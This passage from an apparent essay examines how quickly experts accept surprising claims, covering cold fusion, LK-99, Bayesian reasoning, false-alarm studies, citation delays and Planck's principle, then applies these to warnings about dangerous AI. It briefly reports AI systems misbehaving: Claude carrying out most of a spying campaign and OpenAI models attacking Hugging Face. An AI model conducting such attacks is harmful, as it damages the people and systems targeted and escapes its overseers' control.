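Physicists were unusually willing to listen in 1989 because a recent discovery had shocked them. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported a ceramic that superconducted, or carried electricity without resistance, at about 30 kelvins (−243 °C). The previous record was 23 kelvins, and Goodstein recalls that physicists thought 35 was the limit. Within months researchers had made materials that superconducted at close to 100 kelvins.

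*Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler, 2017) describes widespread scepticism about the superconducting ceramic that Bednorz and Müller reported in 1986. The scepticism "melted away" once several other groups had repeated the finding. A group in Tokyo had done so by the end of 1986, a few months after their report appeared, and Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize in 1987. Physicists still don't fully understand why these materials superconduct.

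Goodstein gives two explanations for why cold fusion failed where the superconducting ceramic succeeded. In one passage he mainly blames cold fusion's conflict with accepted theory. In another he says Pons and Fleischmann would very likely have won a Nobel Prize if they had published a recipe that worked every time. The second explanation is better, since the ceramic also broke a rule that physicists believed. But that rule was weaker, because the supposed limit on superconductors was largely a summary of what people had managed so far. By Goodstein's account, the chance of two deuterium nuclei fusing at their normal distance in a molecule is too small by a factor of at least 10⁴⁰ to explain the Utah results. Physicists were right to ask for much better evidence before accepting cold fusion.

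Shiffrin and colleagues also write that no other laboratory confirmed cold fusion, which makes the claim seem easier to doubt than it was. In April 1989 an outsider could cite results from Texas, Stanford and Italy as independent confirmation. But those results did not agree with Utah's or with one another. The Utah group reported a fourfold gain and the Texas group at most a quarter more heat than it put in, while the Italian group had not measured heat.

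A more recent claim about superconductors shows that publishing a recipe can help other laboratories refute a claim as quickly as confirm it. On 22 July 2023 a group in South Korea posted two papers about LK-99, a grey-black compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, which they said superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Their evidence included a sudden drop in resistance at about 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. They had published the recipe, so laboratories around the world began making LK-99 within days. Researchers soon noticed that copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples, changes its structure at about 104 °C and becomes much more conductive. Ordinary magnetism could explain the floating. By mid-August, less than four weeks after the papers appeared, a German group had grown pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they hardly conducted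 electricity. The false claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was refuted even faster, because the man who kept the list of problems could check it himself.

### The arithmetic of doubt

An expert can be right to doubt a surprising claim even when the evidence looks good. Suppose that 1% of claims as startling as cold fusion are true, and that a first look, such as reading the paper and questioning the authors, passes 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, but the pass rates are fairly generous estimates of a first look's accuracy.

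Take 10,000 such claims. A hundred are true, and 90 of those pass. The other 9,900 are false, and 5% of those, or 495, also pass. So 585 claims pass in all, and the chance that any one of them is true is

90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

The first look raised the chance that the claim is true from 1% to 15%. But false claims were so much more common to begin with that they still outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

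Now another laboratory repeats the experiment and gets the same result. Suppose that this is ten times likelier if the claim is true. The easiest way to work out the effect is with odds, the ratio of true claims to false ones. Before the repetition the odds were 90 to 495. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, says to multiply them by ten, which gives 900 to 495. The chance that the claim is true is now

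900 ÷ (900 + 495) ≈ 65%

A second repetition of the same quality would raise it to about 95%.

Failed repetitions also count as evidence. If a repetition succeeds 90% of the time when a claim is true and 9% of the time when it is false, which keeps the ratio at ten, then a failure is about nine times likelier when the claim is false. One success and one failure therefore almost cancel out, leaving the chance that the claim is true at about 17%. Cold fusion had a handful of successful repetitions and many more failures.

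Each reported success should also have raised the odds that the claim was true by less than a factor of ten. Two laboratories that both forget to stir the water can get the same wrong answer, so the second result adds little evidence. Goodstein remembers that groups who seemed to succeed held press conferences, while most of those who failed quietly went back to other work. If a hundred laboratories try an experiment and only the successes make the news, we should expect a few confirmations even when the effect isn't real.

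The result depends most on the assumption that 1% of startling claims are true. If 10% were true, a claim that passed the first look would have a 67% chance of being true before anyone had repeated the work. Nobody has counted startling claims carefully enough to say which figure is closer, and the true share surely differs between fields.

On the original numbers, an expert who called all 585 claims "probably false" after the first look would be right 495 times and wrong 90 times. But it would be unreasonable to refuse to look at the repetitions, as most geologists did with the magnetic evidence for continental drift in the 1950s.

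### Late lessons and false alarms

Doubting a warning can do more harm than doubting a discovery, so it would help to know how often warnings turn out to be false. The best-known attempt to find out began with a collection of true warnings, *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in 2001. Its 14 case histories included asbestos, radiation and "mad cow" disease. In the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors say they asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did or failed to do about it. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that they also told authors to judge decisions by what people knew at the time.

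The cases are often damning. Officials ignored sound early warnings about asbestos, for example, and hundreds of thousands of people have died or will die of the cancer it causes. But every warning in the volume deserved more attention than it got, so the collection has the same defect as a collection of vindicated discoveries. The editors knew this and looked for cases in which a government had taken precautions against a danger that didn't exist. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they thought good enough to include.

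A hostile review, Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), called most of the volume's lessons obvious and some harmful. It objected particularly to the advice that governments should allow for dangers nobody has thought of yet, because almost any invention might have some. That objection is fair, but the review was less convincing when it called the damage to the ozone layer "a complete surprise", since Molina and Rowland had predicted ozone loss 11 years before the hole was reported.

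The agency's second report, in 2013, tried to fill the gap. For their chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms about health or the environment. They built on a study they had published with a colleague, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have taken regulatory action against the suspected danger, and later evidence must have shown with at least 67% confidence that the danger did not exist. Their table sorts the cases like this:

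| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| The precaution created another danger | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real dangers included acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics had dismissed as scares. The four false alarms were all American. Regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. They held back food irradiation for years after there was good evidence that irradiated food was safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it feared that the previous year's blight would return. The blight did return, but it did far less damage.

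The fourth was swine flu, the only one in which the precaution killed people. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and he said he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among them than among unvaccinated people. The government stopped the programme in December, and the epidemic never occurred.

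Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible because new strains had always led to epidemics before. That justifies making the vaccine, but it is a weaker reason for giving it to people before anyone outside Fort Dix had caught the disease. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials rejected this in private because they thought the vaccine would take too long to distribute, and the committee never properly discussed it.

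Hansen and Tickner's figures can't support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". They counted four false alarms among 88 cases, but the cases were complaints about supposed false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. The count therefore mainly shows that those critics were often wrong. To learn how often warnings are false, researchers would have to list the warnings first, without knowing how they turned out.

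Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also lowers their count. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened enough British parents to lower vaccination rates. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine, although it was a harmful false alarm in the ordinary sense. The 32 uncertain cases matter even more, because the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list, if all of them proved false.

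Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count but also objects that the original study called some risks real when nobody had shown any harm. According to Cox, the study sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and sometimes took a disputed statistical association for a cause. The list of real dangers does contain some odd entries, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration classes as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that anyone could try.

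## How long the delays were and what caused them

The table below gives the five dates for each result. Both intervals end when specialists accepted the result. Figures in brackets use the earliest defensible date for the decisive evidence.

| Result | First claim | Decisive evidence | Specialists' acceptance | Wider acceptance | Official action | Time from first claim | Acceptance delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
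| Powered flight | Dec 1903 | Oct 1905 | Aug 1908 | Aug–Sept 1908 | Feb 1908 | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Continental drift | 1912 | 1966 (1959) | 1966–67 | 1967 | None | About 55 years | Up to 1 year (8 years) |
| Bacteria cause ulcers | Late 1982 | Feb 1993 (Dec 1988) | Feb 1994 | After 1994 | Feb 1994 | About 11 years | 1 year (5 years) |
| Nuclear fission | Jan 1939 | Jan 1939 | Jan 1939 | Early 1939 | Oct 1939 | Weeks | Weeks |
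| Chain reaction and bomb | March 1939 | Dec 1942 | July–Nov 1941 | Aug 1945 | Oct 1941 | About 2½ years | None (a year early) |
| CFCs destroy ozone | June 1974 | Sept 1987 | March 1988 | 1988 | 1978 (sprays), Sept 1987 (treaty) | Nearly 14 years | 6 months |
| Ozone hole | May 1985 | Aug 1986 | 1986 | 1986 | Sept 1987 | 15 months at most | None |
| Deep learning for vision | Oct 2012 | Oct 2012 (score), Nov 2013 (method) | Oct 2012, Nov 2013 | From Nov 2012 | Early 2013 | Days (score), 13 months (method) | None |
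| AI proofs | 20 May 2026 (unit distance), 20 Nov 2026 (Riemann) | 20 May, 21 Nov 2026 | 20 May, 21 Nov 2026 | 21 Nov 2026 (Riemann) | Sept 2026 | A day or less | None |
| Claude did most of a spying campaign | Nov 2025 | Open | Open | Partial | Open | Over a year so far | Not yet begun |
| Mythos Preview's leap in exploiting flaws | April 2026 | April–June 2026 | June 2026 | Partial | April 2026 (Anthropic) | About 2 months | Up to 2 months |

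Cold fusion, LK-99 and the false Erdős claim are missing because decisive evidence for them never came.

Powered flight is the only case in which specialists took much more than a year to accept the result after the decisive evidence arrived. Waiting for that evidence took up about 54 of the 55 years of delay for continental drift and ten of the 11 for ulcers, but less than half of the delay for flight.

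These dates may make experts look quicker to accept the evidence than they were, because anyone who dates the decisive evidence already knows when people changed their minds. The dates in brackets partly guard against this. Using them raises the delay to eight years for continental drift and five for ulcers, both still less than half the delay counted from the first claim.

How long the evidence took to arrive often had little to do with anyone's opinion of the idea. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a later work in which Oreskes credits the Cold War with the expansion of geophysics that settled the argument over continental drift. Oreskes also notes that the US Office of Naval Research had been paying for studies of the sea floor for military purposes.

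Physicists accepted fission in 1939 about as quickly as vision researchers accepted AlexNet's score in 2012, so acceptance did not simply speed up as science modernised. Official action also came at no consistent stage. The United States, for example, banned most CFC sprays nine years before anyone had decisive evidence.

### What separates the slow cases from the fast ones

Bornmann and Marx blame the cool reception of continental drift on Wegener's lack of a plausible mechanism. Oreskes disagrees. Geologists had at least two other proposed mechanisms besides Holmes's currents. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer beneath them. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat melted the layer from time to time, allowing small forces to move the continents.

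A missing mechanism is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't seem to stop experts from accepting a result once they have that evidence. Geologists accepted plate tectonics without knowing what drove the plates, and physicists accepted superconducting ceramics that they still can't fully explain. Biologists did much the same with evolution. According to Larson, who has written on the reception of Darwinism, more and more scientists accepted that species had evolved, while support for Darwin's explanation, natural selection, fell so far that by 1900 biologists were speaking of its demise.

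The cases divide much more clearly by whether outsiders could check the result. A physicist could repeat the fission experiment in an afternoon, and anyone with enough computing power could run the Riemann proof through a checker. The Wrights' critics could not watch a flight, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet check how much of the spying campaign Claude carried out. Other researchers could repeat the work on ulcers and continental drift, but the ulcer work required years of studying patients and the drift work required a research ship.

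This finding follows partly from the definitions. Decisive evidence usually includes independent confirmation, so when a result is hard to check, its decisive evidence is dated later and the time from first claim is longer. Difficulty in checking can lengthen the acceptance delay only if good evidence exists that doubters can't see, as with the Wrights, or can't follow, as with the magnetism of old rocks.

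Secrecy makes a result harder to check, but it matters less if a trusted outsider can examine the result. Although Anthropic kept most of its evidence about Mythos Preview private, the AI Security Institute could test the model, and specialists had accepted part of the claim by June. The Wrights, by contrast, refused to fly for the officials and experts who asked.

Earlier false claims seem to delay acceptance mainly when people can't or won't check the new one. Almost every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been wrong, yet mathematicians accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof in about a day. The War Department had heard from many cranks and did nothing to check the Wrights' claim.

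Being an outsider doesn't reliably explain the delays either. Wegener was a meteorologist, the Wrights made bicycles and Marshall was a trainee, which fits the popular story of the lone genius against the establishment. But an AI model is about as far outside the mathematical profession as an author can be. Holmes was a geologist, and many colleagues read and cited his papers on continental drift, but he hardly weakened American opposition to it.

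Careers and profits were also threatened in both slow and fast cases. Many mathematicians feared for their profession and accepted the proofs anyway. The makers of ulcer drugs did not resist the bacterial theory. Stewart found that geologists who had published more were more hostile to drift, which suggests that careers had some effect, though these geologists may also have known more of the objections. Money seems to have affected conduct more than belief. Du Pont opposed limits on CFCs for more than a decade, and many doctors kept prescribing acid-reducing drugs alone after specialists had recommended antibiotics.

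A duty to investigate new claims probably makes officials more likely to do so, but these cases are too few to show how much. The US Army's Board could answer the Wrights with a standard paragraph because nobody required it to send an officer to Dayton, whereas the AI Security Institute exists to test models and did so promptly. But the French War Ministry sent a commission to Dayton without any special duty to do so, and Briggs locked the British papers in his safe even though Roosevelt had appointed his committee to look into uranium.

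The table also can't separate causes that occurred together. The Wrights were secretive and unknown, Langley had just failed, and the officials weren't interested. The best evidence that secrecy mattered most is that the French stopped doubting the Wrights within days of Wilbur's first public flight, though he was still an outsider, a bicycle maker from Dayton.

### Papers that other researchers ignored for decades

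Eleven rows are too few to show how common long delays are. Information scientists have searched far larger samples for papers with delayed recognition, which they now call Sleeping Beauties. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 million papers published over more than a century.

They gave every paper a score instead of deciding in advance how long it had to sleep. Picture a graph of a paper's citations in each year, with a straight line from the year of publication to the year when citations peaked. The score *B* measures how far the paper fell below that line:

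*B* = sum, over the years up to the peak, of (height of the line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

Suppose a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20. The line rises by two a year, so the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to a *B* of 90. If the citations had also risen by two a year, *B* would be zero. The highest score is 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption, the way substances stick to surfaces. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

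The scores ran smoothly from ordinary papers to extreme ones, with no clear cutoff for a Sleeping Beauty. But the vast majority of papers had low scores, so Ke and colleagues overstate their case when they call Sleeping Beauties "far from exceptional". People's heights also vary smoothly, and very tall people are still rare. The team also left out papers that nobody had cited, so the sample can't include an important paper that everyone overlooked.

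Studies that use fixed citation thresholds find few cases of delayed recognition. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in 1,000 of becoming a Sleeping Beauty. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) identifies 989,205 physics papers that went uncited for five years. Only 52, or about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years.

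Most of the neglected papers were probably unimportant, so these figures don't measure how often important papers are recognized late. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, offer a better comparison, though for pairs of papers. They reasoned that new ideas often combine two old ones, so they looked at which papers later authors cited together. Of 940 million pairs, 1,196 (about one in 790,000) were rarely cited together for at least ten years before becoming popular. But only 51,613 pairs ever became popular, and 2.3% of those were delayed.

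Citations measure only attention, so even 2.3% is not a rate of disbelief. Zhao and colleagues list resistance to new ideas as one of many proposed causes of delay, along with too much to read, authors who write badly and authors who don't promote their work. Citation counts alone can't distinguish between these causes.

Several of the highest-scoring papers describe methods that hardly anyone would have disputed. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper describes a statistical technique now called principal component analysis, and Edwin Wilson's 1927 paper gives a better way to calculate the margin of error for a proportion. Citations to both rose sharply around 2000, probably because people in other fields found a use for the methods. Statisticians surely had not doubted the algebra until then. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their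 own discipline.

By contrast, Wegener's book drew quick reactions, as Bornmann and Marx point out, and most were critical. A citation count would make his idea look promptly recognized, even though most geologists rejected it. It also would not measure how readily statisticians would have agreed with Pearson if asked.

Albert Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, which questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete, had the 14th-highest score, and its citations began to rise sharply in 1994. This is further evidence that famous scientists, and not only outsiders, can wait for their work to be recognized.

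More recently, researchers have studied whether unusual work takes longer to be accepted than ordinary work. Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, measured how unusual each paper's combination of sources was and how disruptive the paper was. A paper is more disruptive when later authors cite it without citing the older work it draws on. Unusual papers were nearly twice as likely to be disruptive, but their disruption scores took ten years or more to settle.

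Some of this decade-long delay comes from the measure itself rather than from resistance. Lin and colleagues expected people who cite a paper soon after it appears to cite its sources too, which keeps its early score low whether or not anyone doubts the paper. The link with novelty is also very weak for individual papers, with a correlation of only −0.05 between conventional sources and disruption.

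Inventors seem to notice novel work sooner. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) matched 3.8 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999 with American patents. Patents cited about 14% of the most novel papers and 8% of the least novel. Among the papers that patents cited, the novel ones received their first patent citation sooner. A patent may cite a paper only as background, so these citations are weak evidence that inventors relied on the work, but they are hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to look at new ideas.

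There is better evidence of bias against research that nobody has done yet. Ke describes a funding study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers systematically marked down novel proposals. These reviewers were making forecasts, not rejecting a demonstration, but they may delay the demonstration.

### What is left of Planck's principle

Most of the acceptance delays in the table are far too short to fit the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die. Ruse writes that geologists accepted continental drift almost overnight, and the period from April 1966 to the following spring was too short for many of them to have died.

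Planck's own experience is a poor example of his principle. As a young man he struggled to interest physicists in his work on heat, but by his own rough account they all accepted it little more than ten years later. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested the principle in 1978 by examining how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Among the scientists who accepted evolution by 1869, the older ones did so as quickly as the younger ones. But the minority who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it, so Hektoen's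 statement that the study found no influence of age is slightly too simple.

Older scientists were quicker to accept plate tectonics at first. A study that Hektoen International also cites used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to determine when each accepted the theory that continents move. Those who had accepted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. After 1966, when the theory had become respectable, the gap narrowed and then reversed.

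One explanation is that young scientists risk their careers by backing a theory most of their field rejects, while established scientists' careers can survive being wrong, and that once the theory is safe to support, younger scientists have less to unlearn. The 19 years is a rough figure because very few of the 96 had adopted the theory by 1963. It also seems to conflict with Stewart's finding about much-published geologists, though he studied earlier decades and counted publications rather than years.

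The best evidence for Planck's claim comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), although the study did not measure belief. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research. The team used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, then compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. Changes that affected both groups, such as general growth in publishing, would therefore cancel out.

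After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the overall change should be roughly

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

which is close to the 5.2% that the team measured directly, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The growth among non-collaborators was greatest for the best work. Their output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different earlier research.

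Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leading scientists had kept newcomers out by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. In some subfields, though, surviving collaborators with influence over funding or publication seem to have kept newcomers away.

These findings do not show that anyone refused to believe a demonstrated result. The study covers ordinary research in biomedicine, where there is usually no single new truth to accept or reject, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields that are organised differently. They also write that the idea of established scientists being slower to accept revolutionary theories has "received little empirical support whenever it has been put to the test". Lin and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that old perspectives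 die with the people who hold them, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Younger scientists seem more willing to try new ideas. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which draws on the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946, shows that younger researchers' papers more often build on recent ideas. But the teams most likely to try new ideas combined a young first author with a more experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, so older scientists often helped to try them.

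The evidence therefore supports Planck's principle mainly as a claim about what scientists choose to work on. Eminent people can discourage others from pursuing an idea, which may delay the decisive evidence, but most opponents change their minds once that evidence arrives. However, this conclusion comes from studies of theories that were eventually accepted. If older scientists are slower to accept all new claims, they will also be slower to accept false ones such as cold fusion, and the studies of age did not test whether this caution does more good than harm.

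### Hand-picked examples

Writers on the dangers of AI tend to use the same few stories about experts who misjudged a technology. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird examined the ones Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky rely on. They include Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away, Fermi's view that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine", and the public's surprise at the bombing of Hiroshima. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has also used the Fermi story.

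Aird thought all of these cases were less clear than they look. Rutherford's forecast failed partly because it provoked Szilard, and Rutherford may even have been trying to hide a possible weapon. Hiroshima surprised the public partly because governments had kept the bomb secret. Aird also checked the first and last quotations in an online list of eminent people who had called flight impossible, and found support for the first but no source for the last.

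The more serious objection is that people select these stories because the experts were wrong. Suppose experts have made 10,000 forecasts about technology and 99% were right. Someone looking for four good anecdotes would still find them among the 100 failures, just as they would if 99% had been wrong. The anecdotes are therefore almost no help in judging how reliable experts are. Aird also suggested that the repeated use of murky examples is weak evidence that clear ones are scarce.

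Aird agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky that an expert's confident dismissal is not enough reason to ignore a danger, and argued only that these cases supported them less clearly than they implied. Some readers objected even to that. One said that every fact Aird had checked was accurate and that the rest was speculation about what might have happened. The same reader pointed out that Rutherford's forecast was still wrong even though it provoked its own refutation, and that if dismissals often backfire like this, experts are even less reliable than Ord and Yudkowsky thought. Aird partly conceded this.

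Another reader argued that Fermi's story still shows how hard such forecasts are, regardless of his ten per cent figure, because four years before he built a reactor he lacked most of the information he needed to know whether one was possible. A further reply was that people can always find an excuse for a bad forecast, and that Aird had not shown these four to be worse examples than the average 20th-century prediction.

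The best reply, from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, was that hand-picked cases can be useful evidence if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and the aeroplane and the atomic bomb both took nearly everyone by surprise, then there is at least a 2% chance that another important technology will too. The reasoning is sound, but the aeroplane is a doubtful example of a surprise, since many people had expected it and only failed to notice when it arrived.

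Aird's objection also applies to the table. Flight, continental drift and ulcers are famous because experts seemed slow to accept them, and fission and AlexNet are convenient contrasts because they were accepted quickly. We therefore can't infer anything about discoveries in general from the average delay or the proportion of fast cases.

Even in a hand-picked sample, one good case can refute a general rule. It is enough to show that experts can accept a result without a mechanism, or that most of them can miss decisive evidence for almost three years. The sample is also biased towards cases remembered for extreme resistance, such as continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers. If even those delays were mostly waits for evidence, less famous ones may have been too.

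But the table can't include a true result that experts dismissed and nobody ever revived. It also can't show how often experts are slow, because that would require a sample chosen without regard to how experts reacted. To build one, Kokotajlo suggested starting with the research group AI Impacts' collection of technologies that advanced much faster than the previous trend. Researchers could then look up how much each one surprised the people working on it at the time.

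## What the delays imply for warning signs of dangerous AI

In most of these cases, the wait for decisive evidence was much longer than the time experts then took to accept it. Waiting for decisive evidence is usually fine for a discovery, but it can be disastrous for a warning, because the decisive evidence of a danger may be the harm itself. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may have no time left to prepare.

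### Smoke without an alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever make it socially safe to react to advanced AI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10%. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

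If each of three students had a 75% chance of reacting, whatever the others did, the chance that none of them reacted would be 0.25³, or less than 2%. In fact, nobody reacted in 63% of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap that big.

Yudkowsky thought the students who stayed in a room filling with smoke were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but people leave the building when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too. He expected no such alarm for AI. People could dispute every sign, and most experts would go on calling advanced AI distant until they could see how to build it.

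Experts could keep forecasting the same time remaining without making any mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need another 20 rolls, even just before rolling the 1. A forecaster who can't measure how much work remains is in a similar position, so a forecast that never gets shorter is not a reason to relax.

Some of his other evidence was weaker. He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one was confident that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A result a few months later was still below 80%, so the anecdote shows that the experts were hesitant, but not that they were wrong.

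He also cited a survey in which some AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every job within 121 years, while others, asked about every task, said 44 years. The gap suggests that few of them had a considered forecast. But the first group had first answered a series of questions about particular jobs, which may have led them to give a later date.

Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agreed that people in groups often react too little because they fear embarrassment, but doubted that an alarm is usually what changes this, since people mostly come to take a danger seriously gradually, as evidence accumulates and they talk to each other. The students in the smoky room had only a few minutes and hardly spoke, while people have argued about AI for years. The experiment also can't show that embarrassment kept the students from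 reacting, because they may have taken the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless.

The older cases support both of them. In 1907 German officials would not sign a contract with the Wrights because they feared it might make them a laughing stock, which is the fear Yudkowsky describes. But the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978 after four years of argument and measurement, without any single alarming event.

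Events since 2017 have mostly supported Grace's view. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to keep publishing articles against alarm until very late. But in September 2026, several of them called for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). No single event had made such a call respectable. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had changed his mind that year because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

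Yudkowsky was right that people would dispute every sign. Amodei admitted that the attack was "easy to dismiss" because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and two days later President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. By late 2026 an executive could say without embarrassment that AI was dangerous, but people still disagreed about how dangerous it was and what to do about it.

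### What a delay costs

Waiting is more expensive when a technology moves quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. After *t* years, then,

price = starting price ÷ 13ᵗ

Suppose an AI model can do something dangerous for $10,000 when experts first notice the ability. The price after different delays would be:

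| Delay | Times cheaper | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.9 | $3,400 |
| 2 years | 169 | $59 |
| 2 years 10 months | 1,400 | $7 |

About five months passed between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and Trump's "hoax" post. The last row shows how long French aviators took to accept the Wrights' 24-mile flight. The price of aeroplanes barely changed in that time, but during a similar delay over AI, an ability that only a rich organisation could afford at first could become cheap enough for anyone.

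The early months may matter more than the average rate of price decline suggests. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the faster rate, an ability becomes six times cheaper during a five-month delay, compared with three times cheaper at the average rate.

Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found prices falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another. At the lower rate, a two-year delay makes an ability about ten times cheaper, rather than 169 times. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that finished work needs retries and human checking, which may not get cheaper as fast, and that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors have paid for part of the fall. Both objections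 are reasonable, though a criminal who buys a subsidised service still benefits from the low price.

A company can ban an account, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home computer are a year or less behind the best models of any kind. If the same lag applies to hacking, which Epoch AI's general tests didn't measure, defenders have about a year to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears. Cheap AI also helps defenders who use it to find and repair flaws.

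### Acting on a 15% chance

Officials don't have to believe a warning to have good reason to act on it. The usual rule is to act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss that the precaution would prevent if so, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Fermi called a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction remote, but by this rule it was plenty of reason to spend a few thousand dollars on graphite.

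Suppose early tests suggest that a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals. Officials think there is a 15% chance that the warning is right, the same as for a startling claim after a favourable first look in the cold fusion arithmetic. If it is right, the attacks will do $1 billion of damage. They have two options:

- The developer can give the model to the hospitals' software suppliers six weeks before anybody else. This costs $10 million and would prevent half the damage. The expected saving is 0.15 × $500 million = $75 million, so it is well worth doing.
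- The developer can shelve the model for a year. This costs $400 million and would prevent all the damage. The expected saving is 0.15 × $1 billion = $150 million, so it isn't worth doing.

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of danger is at least its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. That threshold is 2% for the head start and 40% for shelving the model. Two officials who put the danger at 5% and 35% would disagree strongly about the evidence, but both should choose the head start and neither should shelve the model.

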